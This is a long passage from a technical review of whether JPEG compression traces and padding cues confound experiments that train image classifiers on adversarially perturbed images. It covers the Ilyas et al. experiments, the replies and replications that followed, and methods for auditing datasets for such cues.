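# JPEG compression and padding cues as confounds in adversarial perturbation experiments

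## Background: adversarial perturbations, JPEG compression, padding and confounds

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to alter the output of an image classifier, which assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. People often cannot see the change. Perturbations are a security problem, but researchers also use them to try to work out what a classifier learned from its data. They observe which changes alter its output, or train a second classifier on the changed images. This inference can go wrong because classes in a dataset can differ in the compression and padding of their files as well as in what the pictures show, and a perturbation may carry those differences too.

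Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs of aeroplanes, dogs and other subjects, and the aeroplane photographs came from a website that saves its files at a lower JPEG quality than the sources of the other photographs. A researcher perturbs a photograph of a dog until the output changes from "dog" to "aeroplane". The perturbation may have added a faint trace of wings, or it may have added the pixel pattern that low-quality compression leaves behind, which also predicts "aeroplane" in this training set. The output changes in the same way in either case, and looking at the perturbation rarely shows which was added, because it usually looks like noise.

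Storage settings also vary with class in real data, though far less than in the invented aeroplane example. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured the association between class and JPEG settings in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (the class fixes the setting). The value was 0.047 in the 1,000-class version and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet21k. These low values do not by themselves show that any perturbation has carried a compression pattern.

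### How an attack computes a perturbation

A classifier has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Its loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly its output on image x fits label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. If the classifier gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.01 for the dog photograph, the loss for that label is about 4.6; at a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.1. Training changes θ to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps θ fixed and changes the image.

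To know which way to change it, the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This is a list with one entry for every pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. The simplest attack moves every value once, by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its entry. Projected gradient descent repeats the move in smaller steps and keeps the result close to the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the update for an attack that raises the loss on the correct label. To push an image towards a chosen target class t, the attack lowers the loss on t instead, so the sign flips:

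$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{k} - \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, t)\right)\right)$$

Here k counts the steps, α is the step size, S is the set of allowed perturbations, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest allowed point if a step takes it outside the limit. Consider one pixel with an original value of 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, a step size of 2 and a limit of 8. If the gradient entry is negative, raising the pixel lowers the "aeroplane" loss, so the attack raises it to 102. If the sign stays the same, the pixel reaches 108 after four steps. A fifth step would make it 110, so the projection returns it to 108. Each step also changes every other pixel according to the sign of its own gradient entry, and the attack recomputes the gradient after each step.

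Two kinds of limit are common. Under an L-infinity limit, no single value may change by more than ε, and projection clips each value, as in the example. Under an L2 limit, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed ε. Projection then shrinks the whole perturbation in proportion, and the attack usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, rather than along its signs. An L2 limit allows larger changes in one part of an image if the rest changes less. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, an L2 limit of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 allows an even change of about 2.3 grey levels out of 255 everywhere, or about 6.6 levels if the attack changes only the outermost ring of pixels. Under an L-infinity limit, leaving the centre unchanged does not allow larger changes at the border.

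Attacks often start from a random point inside the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues ran up to 100,000 such restarts on individual images from two small benchmarks, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The final losses clustered tightly, but the end points lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees from one another. Those attacks raised the loss rather than aiming at a target, but for targeted attacks too, many different perturbations probably work about equally well, so success alone does not identify the pattern responsible.

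### What JPEG compression leaves in the pixels

JPEG is a lossy format that makes files smaller by discarding detail people are unlikely to notice. An encoder first converts red, green and blue values into one brightness channel (luminance) and two colour channels (chrominance). It then usually stores the colour channels at reduced resolution, which is called chroma subsampling. The 4:2:0 setting halves their resolution horizontally and vertically, while 4:4:4 keeps them at full resolution.

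The rest happens in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. In the standard that ITU (1992), the United Nations telecommunications agency, published, the encoder subtracts 128 from each 8-bit value and applies the discrete cosine transform:

$$S_{vu} = \tfrac{1}{4} C_u C_v \sum_{x=0}^{7} \sum_{y=0}^{7} s_{yx} \cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16} \cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

C is 1/√2 when its index is zero and 1 otherwise. The transform converts the 64 pixel values s into 64 coefficients S. One of them is proportional to the block's average, and each of the others gives the strength of a wave pattern of a particular fineness and direction. Apart from computer rounding, this step loses no information. The encoder then discards information through quantisation, dividing each coefficient by an integer step Q from a table and rounding to the nearest whole number. The decoder multiplies by Q again but cannot recover what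 this rounding removed.

The quality setting chooses the table. ITU prescribed no default and printed example tables only, with separate ones for luminance and chrominance. Much software scales those examples up or down. According to *JPEG quality estimation using simple least squares matching of quantization tables* (2024), the luminance example, whose first row begins 16, 11, 10, 16, corresponds to quality 50. Take the second entry of that row and a coefficient of 38.4:

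| Quality | Step Q | 38.4 ÷ Q | Stored integer | Value after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 3.49 | 3 | 33 |
| 75 | 6 | 6.40 | 6 | 36 |
| 90 | 2 | 19.20 | 19 | 38 |

Quantization steps are much larger for fine detail. The last entry of the quality-50 table is 99, so every coefficient in that position between −49 and 49 decodes to zero. Because programs may use their own tables, two websites that both use "quality 90" may leave different patterns.

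They leave the compression trace. In the quality-75 file, that coefficient must be a multiple of 6 in every block, such as 30, 36 or 42. The decoder then turns the coefficients back into pixels and rounds those to whole numbers, which spreads the coefficient values slightly around the multiples. *Identification of Bitmap Compression History* (Fan and de Queiroz, 2003) models this spread as a bell curve with a variance of 1/12, or a typical error of about 0.3. This is small compared with a spacing of 6, but at quality 100, where the spacing is 1 for every coefficient, the clusters run together. The method also looks for small jumps where blocks meet by comparing pixel differences across block edges with those inside blocks. Fan and de Queiroz report detecting compression up to quality 95, though with the fixed threshold in their tests most detections stopped at about 90.

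Earlier JPEG compression can be detected from pixel values alone, without the file header. *JPEG Compression History Estimation for Color Images* (Neelamani, de Queiroz and colleagues, 2006) addresses this problem for colour images, and a later detector by Nikoukhah, Colom and colleagues (2022) also uses only pixel values. Converting a JPEG photograph to a lossless format such as PNG therefore removes the JPEG header but keeps the compression traces in the pixels. Cropping shifts the block grid. Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels and blurs the clusters of DCT coefficients, and how much a classifier can still detect after its input pipeline resizes the image has to be measured.

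Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) studied JPEG compression as a defence against adversarial perturbations in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*. They observed that nearly all image datasets consist of JPEG files and that a perturbation will almost certainly push an image off the grid of values that JPEG allows. They perturbed ImageNet photographs with the one-step sign attack and recompressed them at quality 75. For changes of one grey level, the average probability of the network's original top class fell from about 0.6 to below 0.15, then recovered to just over 0.4 after recompression. For changes of 5 or 10 levels, recompression hardly helped. Adding the same compression errors in shuffled order did not help even at one level, so the arrangement of the errors mattered, not just their size. This is good evidence that JPEG rounding can undo a faint perturbation,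 but the experiment did not test whether the network used compression to tell classes apart.

### Three things called padding

Many classifiers need inputs of one fixed shape, but photographs vary in shape. One remedy is to pad them with black bars, a mirrored strip, or copies of the outermost pixels. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) documents a case involving aeroplane photographs. The researchers scaled images from PASCAL VOC, an object-recognition benchmark, to 256 pixels on the longer side, padded them to a square by copying edge pixels, and cropped out the central 227 by 227 pixels. In some images, maps of which pixels raised the "aeroplane" score highlighted areas along the top and bottom borders.

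The researchers tested this by replacing the border. On aeroplane photographs, every replacement lowered the average "aeroplane" score, with random noise lowering it most and a uniform random colour less. On photographs without aeroplanes, plain borders at the top and bottom raised the score more than plain borders at the sides. The network had learned to detect aeroplanes partly, but not mainly, from smooth strips. The researchers had padded every class by the same rule, but the borders still differed by class because copying the edge of an image gives a smooth strip when the edge shows sky but not when it shows a street.

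Images can also have margins before any preprocessing. MNIST digits are surrounded by an empty border, and catalogue photographs often have a white background around the object. If one class comes mostly from a catalogue and another from holiday snapshots, the width of the margin predicts the class.

Then there is the padding inside the network. A convolution layer slides a small filter across its input, and at the edge the filter needs values from beyond the image; most networks supply zeros. In tests on street scenes, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) found that a network without this zero padding did much worse at outlining objects near the image boundary. The zeros belong to the architecture. They are the same for a dog and an aeroplane and cannot predict a label, though they may help a network register where the image ends, and so make a border in the data easier to use. Added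 borders and built-in margins, by contrast, are properties of the data, and they are what "padding" means from here on. (JPEG encoders also fill out incomplete blocks at the right and bottom edges, but decoders must remove that filler.)

### Confounds, cues and features

A confound is a factor that varies with the one under study and could produce the result by itself. In the opening example, the researcher wants to know whether the classifier learned what aeroplanes look like. Compression varies with aeroplanes in the training set and could flip the output by itself, so it is a confound.

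An artifact cue is a pattern left by how someone collected, stored or processed the images, which predicts the label without depicting the object. A compression trace is an artifact cue when it differs between classes, and a padding cue is an artifact cue in a border or margin. A visual feature belongs to the depicted object or scene. Either can be visible or invisible to people. About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC carry a copyright tag, which is a visible artifact cue, while a fine regularity in a horse's coat could be a visual feature that people cannot see. An available cue may also have little effect on a classifier. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* compares two classifiers on these photographs. An older type, based on Fisher vectors, found horses far more reliably when the tag was present, but the tag made little difference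 to a deep network.

The best-known account of what perturbations reveal uses "feature" in a wider sense. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and images drawn from a distribution D, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

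$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \geq \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ from an allowed set Δ(x):

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ bounded away from zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. Small perturbations can remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

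Neither formula requires a feature to depend on the object in the image, so a compression trace can qualify. Let f be +1 when an image carries the quality-75 trace and −1 when it does not, and suppose that 80% of aeroplane photographs carry it, against 20% of an equal number of others. Then f has mean 0 and variance 1, and its correlation with the label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which makes it a strong useful feature under the definition. If small perturbations can flip f in every image, its worst-case correlation is −1 and it is non-robust. It is also non-robust if they can flip it in more than 37.5% of the images where it indicates the right class.

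Such flips seem to require only small pixel changes, at least for coefficients with small steps. The cosine transform preserves the sum of squares, so moving one coefficient per block by 3, half the spacing at quality 75, requires a typical change of only 3/8 of a grey level per pixel. This calculation concerns only the trace, and a trained network's response to such a shift has to be measured.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is broad, writing that ears or a tail are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. They used the framework to interpret an experiment in which new classifiers learned from perturbed images that appeared mislabelled. Under their definitions, a compression trace could be one of the non-robust features involved. A feature's usefulness also depends on the data distribution D. When test photographs come from the same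 websites as the training photographs, the trace predicts the label in both, so high test accuracy cannot show whether a classifier relies on it. If the test set were reprocessed so that compression and padding no longer depended on class, the same function f would have zero correlation with the label, but the shape of a wing would still predict "aeroplane" about as well as before.

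## The experiments whose conclusions are at stake

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether an adversarial perturbation only exploits an error in one classifier or also carries information that helps classify ordinary images. They trained a second classifier on perturbed images with labels that look wrong, then measured its accuracy on untouched images with the right labels.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

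They first trained a source model, a ResNet-50 (a widely used deep network for images), on the original training set. For each training image x with label y, they chose a target class t and modified the image with 100 steps of projected gradient descent, under an L2 limit, to push the source model's output towards t. They stored the modified image under the label t and dropped y. A photograph of a dog might enter the new training set as "ship" while still looking like a dog to a person. Finally, they trained a student model from scratch on this new set and tested it on the original test set.

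The experiments used two datasets. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small images, and its perturbation limit was 0.5, or about 2.3 grey levels if spread evenly. Restricted ImageNet groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect. Its limit was 3, or about 2 grey levels if spread evenly over images of the usual 224 by 224 pixels.

Each dataset came in two perturbed versions. For the random-target set, the researchers drew t at random from all the classes. For the shifted-target set they always took the next class in the list, so every CIFAR-10 dog became a "frog" and every frog a "horse". The students reached these accuracies on untouched test images:

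| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-target set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet needs a different baseline because 118 of its 203 underlying classes are dogs. If every class supplies equally many test images, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 58%. Neither student's training labels would have led it to do that, though. Random targets spread the labels evenly over the nine classes, and in the shifted-target set all the dog photographs carry some other label.

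A dog's outline is a robust feature because a perturbation this small cannot turn it into the outline of a ship. In the random-target set, the outline is about equally common under every label, so the student can learn little from it. In the shifted-target set, it always comes with the label "frog". A student that learned this association would classify the test dogs as frogs, and its accuracy would fall towards zero. But the CIFAR-10 student gave the correct class for 43.7% of test images and the shifted class for only 16.2%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that works on clean images.

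Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained source model to see whether the result depended on the source model's sensitivity. Adversarial training uses perturbed images with their correct labels, so that small changes alter the model's output much less often. The students' accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with shifted ones. The student trained on shifted targets reached 65.5% when scored against the shifted labels, because it had learned the visible objects under the wrong names.

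Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on a shifted-target set made with the ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also the ones that, after ordinary training, were most often fooled by perturbations from the ResNet-50. They took this as evidence that perturbations transfer between models because the models learn similar non-robust features from the same kind of data.

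In a companion experiment, the researchers took a random training image and altered it until a network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it responded to another image, whose label they then attached. When that network had been adversarially trained, a new classifier given ordinary training on the altered images scored 85.4% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 48.2% on images attacked with an L2 limit of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 4.5% under the same attack. Changing the data alone can therefore make a classifier much harder to fool. But the result does not show what the alteration removed, because a faint compression trace that the adversarially trained network ignored would also have lost its link with the label.

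### What the researchers claimed, and what they did not

The paper's main claim is that classifiers are vulnerable because they respond to brittle features that predict the label. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a set of replies to comments in the online journal Distill, explains this with two imaginary worlds. In one, a perturbation exploits a response that is useless on ordinary images, and better training might remove that response. In the other, the perturbation reverses a feature that helps the classifier get ordinary images right. If standard attacks only exploited useless responses, a student trained on their output would learn to depend on them and fail on the test set. The students did not fail, so at least some of what standard attacks change must be useful.

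In the same replies, Engstrom and colleagues listed two "non-claims". They did not claim that adversarial examples can never be bugs, and they pointed to earlier work showing that overfitting to a limited sample can produce them. They also did not claim that adversarial examples come only from the dataset, since a useful feature may exist in the data without every architecture learning it.

Neither disclaimer addresses where a useful feature comes from, but another of their replies comes close. A commenter, Eric Wallace, had suggested that the student might be distilling the source model, meaning that it copies what the source model has learned. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the student picks up the source model's features, but ruled out a copy of its weights because other architectures could learn from the same images. They gave the example of a moderately accurate model that labels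 green pictures "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A new model trained on those labels would learn the same association and beat chance on real test images. The same reasoning applies to the trace of a particular JPEG table, as long as the trace predicts the class in the test set.

### Robust features in the random-target set

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned whether random targets make robust features useless to the student. A small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature but can shift it slightly. In an example from the reply by Engstrom and colleagues, a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. With random targets, half the cats are labelled "cat" and have a value of 1.1, and the other half are labelled "dog" and have a value of 0.9. Dogs labelled "cat" have a value of −0.9, and those labelled "dog" have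 −1.1. The feature therefore averages 0.1 across images labelled "cat" and −0.1 across images labelled "dog".

A linear classifier can learn from that slight difference, and it would then correctly label every untouched image, where the feature is either 1 or −1. With shifted targets, all the cats are labeled "dog" and have a value of 0.9, while all the dogs are labeled "cat" and have a value of −0.9, so the classifier learns the reverse and mislabels every untouched image.

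Goh measured how much of this happens on CIFAR-10, using ten features from a robust linear classifier. Each feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, so it is possible to calculate how far any perturbation up to a given size can move it. A linear model using only these features scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set when trained on the random-target set, but 6.81%, which is below chance, when trained on the shifted-target set.

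Goh's comment gives these results as 23.5% "out of 88%" and 6.81% "out of 44%", but the 88% is a slip. The 44% agrees with the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10, but their random-target figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. The 88% looks like the 87.9% from the Restricted ImageNet column. Leakage therefore matters more than the comment implies, because 23.5 is about 37% of 63.3 but only 27% of 88. If we count only accuracy above the 10% that guessing would give, the robust features reach 13.5 of the 53.3 points, or about a quarter. Goh also called the result a weak lower bound, since a nonlinear model might get more out of robust features.

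The linear model did worse than guessing on the shifted-target set, which suggests that the attack did not simply reverse these features. It may have been able to, because the features were only certified against perturbations of 0.25 and the attack could use 0.5. But if it had reversed them, the linear model should have done well on the shifted-target set too.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted the concern and wrote that it was one of their main reasons for building the shifted-target set. Goh also considered that set stronger evidence and thought it plausible that non-robust features drive most of its accuracy. The case for non-robust features rests mainly on the shifted-target accuracies of 43.7% and 64.4%, although the 63.3% and 87.9% are more striking.

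In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh raised a separate problem with the definition. The sum of a robust, useful feature and a non-robust, useless one can satisfy the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though neither component is both useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows such mixtures but argued that the shifted-target result rules them out as an explanation. An attack on a mixture would reverse only the useless part and leave the useful part matching the original object, which now has the wrong label. The student would therefore fail on the test set.

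### Perturbations that teach the student nothing

When an attack turns a dog into an aeroplane, it may well make the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used this example to explain how label information gets into a perturbation, and then built an attack that tries to keep it out. The method needs a group of extra classifiers f_i, in this case ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. The attack on classifier f looks for a perturbed image x′ that minimises

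$$L(f, x', t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x', y)\right]$$

The left-hand term pushes f towards the target class, and the other term keeps the ten extra classifiers on the correct class. If the perturbation made the dog look more like an aeroplane to classifiers in general, the ten would also move towards "aeroplane", and the total loss would rise.

Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-target experiment with both kinds of attack. "Transfer" in this table is the rate at which a perturbation made for f also pushes a newly trained ResNet-18 to the target class:

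| Attack | Success on f | Transfer | Student accuracy, correct labels | Student accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fooled f almost as often as the standard one, but its perturbations rarely fooled other networks, and the students learned almost nothing from them that applied to clean images. Instead, the students learned to give the visible objects shifted labels. In Nakkiran's summary, standard projected gradient descent "finds features, but bugs are abundant as well". Nakkiran also rejects the formal definition of non-robust features as vacuous, arguing that every data distribution has some under that definition.

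Engstrom and colleagues did not dispute the experiment. They repeated that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and said the result strengthens the link between transfer and learnable content. They also reported that the non-transferring dataset fits the trend line from their five architectures.

They also argued that standard attacks do more than leak a little useful content, because their shifted-target student's predictions matched the correct labels more often than the shifted ones, by 43.7% to 16.2%. The table above makes that pattern look less dependable. Under the standard L-infinity attack, with a limit of 8 grey levels, the student's predictions matched the shifted labels more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. The L2 student's predictions matched the correct labels more often, but the attack's limit was 2.5, five times the one that Ilyas and colleagues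 used. How far a student's predictions follow the perturbation rather than the visible object evidently depends on the attack and the training set-up. Even so, a 23.7% match with the correct labels is well above what a student that had learned only the misleading objects would score.

The ten extra classifiers were trained on the same dataset as f. If JPEG settings predicted the class in that dataset, all eleven networks could have learned to use the compression traces. The extra loss term would then have discouraged perturbations that imitate those traces, just as it discourages ones that add blue sky. The experiment separates what classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 have in common from the quirks of a single classifier, but it doesn't show whether the shared features come from the image content or from artifacts in the files.

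### Later versions

The basic result has held up well. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated it on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones. With non-transferring perturbations, they got 11.3% and 7.8%. They also took images that an attack had already perturbed and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Standard perturbations still produced the target class 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for non-transferring ones. The learnable perturbations therefore usually survive these operations, but none of the operations re-encodes an image.

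Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, used the idea to protect data from unauthorised training. They perturbed the whole CIFAR-10 training set but kept the original labels. A ResNet-18 trained on it scored 6.25% on clean test images, compared with 94.56% after normal training and 90.52% after training on images with random noise. On the full ImageNet, perturbing each class towards another fixed class cut accuracy from 66.56% to 3.57%, with changes limited to 4 grey levels. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled perturbed images with the source model's wrong predictions, models trained on them did almost as well as models trained on clean data. The random-noise control shows that merely disturbing the pixels does little harm, but it doesn't rule out an effect from a class-specific compression trace, since such a trace is not random noise.

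In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target experiment on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, and got similar results. Students reached a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. Mouton and colleagues conclude that these students must be using only non-robust features. Goh's test is a reason to doubt that the students use nothing else, because Mouton and colleagues did not run the shifted-target version.

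Mouton and colleagues also tested their students on images altered by contrast changes, added noise, blur, JPEG compression and other corruptions. Accuracy fell to only slightly above chance on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. This is the only one of these replications that applied JPEG compression to its test images, but it reported an average over all the corruptions, so the effect of JPEG cannot be isolated. Mouton and colleagues also note that they had no independently sourced test data.

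Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) come closest to a compression experiment in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*. They took CIFAR-10 images perturbed by the method of Fowl and colleagues, compressed them heavily as JPEGs, and trained on the results. Compression raised accuracy on clean test images from 8.17% to 83.87%, close to the 85.38% from training on unperturbed images compressed the same way. Strong compression thus removes nearly all of the harmful effect of these perturbations.

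This result does not show that the perturbations consisted of compression traces. Liu and colleagues found that perturbations made with fully trained models consist mostly of fine detail, and heavy JPEG compression discards fine detail whatever it represents. It would weaken a perturbation that imitated fur as well as one that imitated the rounding of a particular quality setting. They also compressed all classes alike and kept the original labels, so they did not test whether a student had learned anything from differences in compression between classes. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026), which also deals with protecting data, reports that protective perturbations survive JPEG better when the method that creates them includes a simulated JPEG step. This finding also concerns survival, not what the perturbation encodes.

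### Compression and padding remain untested

Together, these experiments vary the target rule, the source model, the attack, the architecture and the labels. None varies compression or padding independently of image content to test whether the student's accuracy changes. No published replication, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have done so.

The omission matters because the test and training images were collected the same way, so a trace that predicts "frog" in one set also predicts it in the other. If the source model has learned such a trace, an attack that pushes a dog image towards "frog" could add a similar trace, and a student model that learned from it would gain accuracy on clean test images.

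Such a cue could pass every control described so far:

- **Shifted targets.** The attack reverses a faint trace along with the other non-robust features, so the trace ends up agreeing with the new label.
- **An adversarially trained source model.** It would probably ignore a faint trace, so its perturbations would not carry one, and the student's accuracy would fall as it did.
- **Other architectures.** They can learn the trace from the same images.
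- **Non-transferring perturbations.** The extra classifiers know the trace too, so the attack avoids it and the student learns nothing from it.

This is a derivation from how the experiments work. Nobody has shown that it happened in CIFAR-10 or Restricted ImageNet.

A wide white margin of padding is a robust feature, because a perturbation of two grey levels cannot create or erase it. In the shifted-target set, the margin would stay with the original object under the wrong label and lower the student's accuracy. The shifted-target set therefore controls for obvious padding cues but not for faint ones, such as a slight texture in a border that looks uniform.

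Ilyas and colleagues tried one other test set, CIFAR-10.1, which Recht and colleagues had built to check whether classifiers had overfitted to the original test images. The shifted-target student scored 44% on it and the random-target student 55%, so overfitting to the original test set is an unlikely explanation. But Recht and colleagues followed the original collection procedure, so a cue that came from the source websites could also appear in the new images. Only a reprocessed test set would break the link between such a cue and the class.

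The association between class and JPEG settings that *Invisible Shortcuts* found in ImageNet also seems too weak to produce 64.4% on nine classes by itself. Compression could still explain part of the result, and the association across all 1,000 classes may not hold for the nine groups. The question is harder to settle for CIFAR-10, because the dataset contains only pixel values, with no record of how the original web images were stored.

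## Measuring whether compression and padding predict the label, and whether the model uses them

A compression or padding cue in the original dataset could have raised the students' accuracy only if it predicted the label there and the source model responded to it. Researchers can check both conditions before computing any perturbations, but they have to check each separately because a model might not use a cue that predicts the label in its training data. For example, the deep network made little use of the copyright tags in PASCAL VOC.

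### What to record about each file

An audit of the data starts with a table that has one row for each image and at least these fields:

| Field | Where to find it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation tables | JPEG header | They identify the compression more exactly than a quality number |
| Chroma subsampling | JPEG header | It controls how much fine colour detail survives |
| Width and height | File header | They determine how far the input pipeline shrinks or enlarges the image |
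| Aspect ratio | Width divided by height | It determines how much padding the image needs to become square, and on which sides |
| Border width and colour | Pixels | They reveal margins and padding already present in the image |

Researchers should take these records from the original downloads, since re-saving a photograph replaces its header. To measure a border, a program can move inwards from each edge until a row or column of pixels varies by more than a small threshold. A threshold of zero would miss some borders, because JPEG compression can leave a white margin slightly uneven. The program can also count a clear sky as a border, so someone has to check a sample of the results.

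Aspect ratio is harder to interpret than the other fields. Photographers often shoot tall subjects in portrait orientation, so the ratio partly reflects the shape of the object. Padding then adds strips at the sides or at the top and bottom, depending on the ratio, and a classifier can learn to use them without recognising the object.

Researchers can run only part of this audit on CIFAR-10, because its images have no file headers and are all the same size. Each image holds only 16 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and the dataset's makers shrank the original web images, which weakens any compression trace. Researchers can still measure borders and run a compression detector on the pixels, but a negative result from the detector is weak evidence that no trace exists.

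### Measuring the association with Cramér's V

To compute Cramér's V for class and JPEG setting, count the images O in each combination of the two. Then work out the count E that independence would predict, which is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of images n. With r classes and c settings,

$$\chi^2=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sum_{j=1}^{c}\frac{(O_{ij}-E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}},\qquad V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\;c-1)}}$$

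Take 200 photographs, half of them of aeroplanes:

| | Quality 75 | Other quality |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 60 | 40 |
| Other subject | 40 | 60 |

If label and quality were independent, each cell would hold 50 photographs. Each count differs from 50 by 10 and contributes 100/50 = 2, so χ² is 8 and V is √(8/200) = 0.2. Someone who saw only the file record could answer "aeroplane" for quality 75 and "other" for the rest, and would be right for 120 of the 200 photographs, or 60%. In a balanced table of this kind, the best possible accuracy from the file record alone is (1 + V)/2.

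Stojnić and colleagues treated each combination of JPEG quality and chroma subsampling as one setting and measured its association with the label, which was 0.047 for the 1,000-class ImageNet and 0.067 for ImageNet21k. In a balanced two-by-two table, an association of 0.047 would raise the accuracy of guessing the label from 50% to about 52.4%. They note that such low values are hard to interpret alone, so they rely on the comparison between the two datasets.

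Some of each V value comes from chance. Even if JPEG settings were unrelated to class, the counts in a finite dataset would not exactly match those expected under independence, and because V cannot be negative, these errors do not cancel out. With r classes and c settings, χ² averages about (r − 1)(c − 1) under independence. If there are fewer settings than classes, V² is χ² divided by n(c − 1), where n is the number of images, so it averages about (r − 1)/n whatever the number of settings. With 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million images, this is 999/1,280,000, and its square root is 0.028. Chance alone would therefore produce a V more than half as large as the reported 0.047.

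Stojnić and colleagues do not mention a correction for this. A rough one subtracts the square of the chance value from the square of the published value, which gives √(0.047² − 0.028²), or about 0.038. If they used the full ImageNet21k, with about 14.2 million images in some 21,800 classes, chance alone would give about 0.039 and the corrected value would be about 0.054. The association is weaker than the published figures suggest, but it is real, because chance variation in so many images is far too small to raise V from 0.028 to 0.047. The order of the two datasets also stays the same. Instead of relying on the formula, researchers can shuffle the class labels several times, recompute V each time, and compare the real value with the shuffled ones.

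The overall V can also be small when a single class has a strong cue. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 equally large classes, and a certain setting appears in half the images in each of 999 classes and in every image in the last one. V is then only about 0.032. The setting could affect an attack towards that last class much more than the overall V suggests, so an audit should also compare each class with the rest. It should use the same labels as the experiment, which for Restricted ImageNet are nine groups rather than 1,000 classes.

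### Predicting the label from file records or borders alone

V takes one field at a time, and with many classes it does not show how accurately that field predicts the label. A more direct test is to train a simple classifier, such as a decision tree, on the file records without any pixels. If it does better on held-out files than always guessing the most common class, the records predict the label. The classifier can also combine fields. For example, quality 75 and large files may each be common in every class, while large files at quality 75 come mostly from one website and one class. Testing on held-out files also largely removes the upward bias that affects V, because patterns that arose by chance in the training records do not help the classifier on new ones.

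A network could learn more or less from compression than the accuracy of this file-record baseline suggests. It could learn more if a website compressed a photograph twice, because the header describes only the last compression, while the pixels may still carry traces of the earlier one. It could learn less if the input pipeline shrinks the photographs so much that a difference in the headers no longer shows in the pixels.

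A second baseline, a classifier that sees only the borders of the images, can test whether padding predicts the label. Research on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays shows how much such a classifier can learn. Early in the pandemic, many groups trained networks for this task, and most took their COVID-19 images from one public repository and their other images from different datasets. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether a network could recognise the source of an X-ray without seeing the lungs. They scaled each image to 360 pixels on its shorter side and blacked out the central 300 by 300 pixels. They then trained AlexNet, an early deep network for images, to tell four datasets apart.

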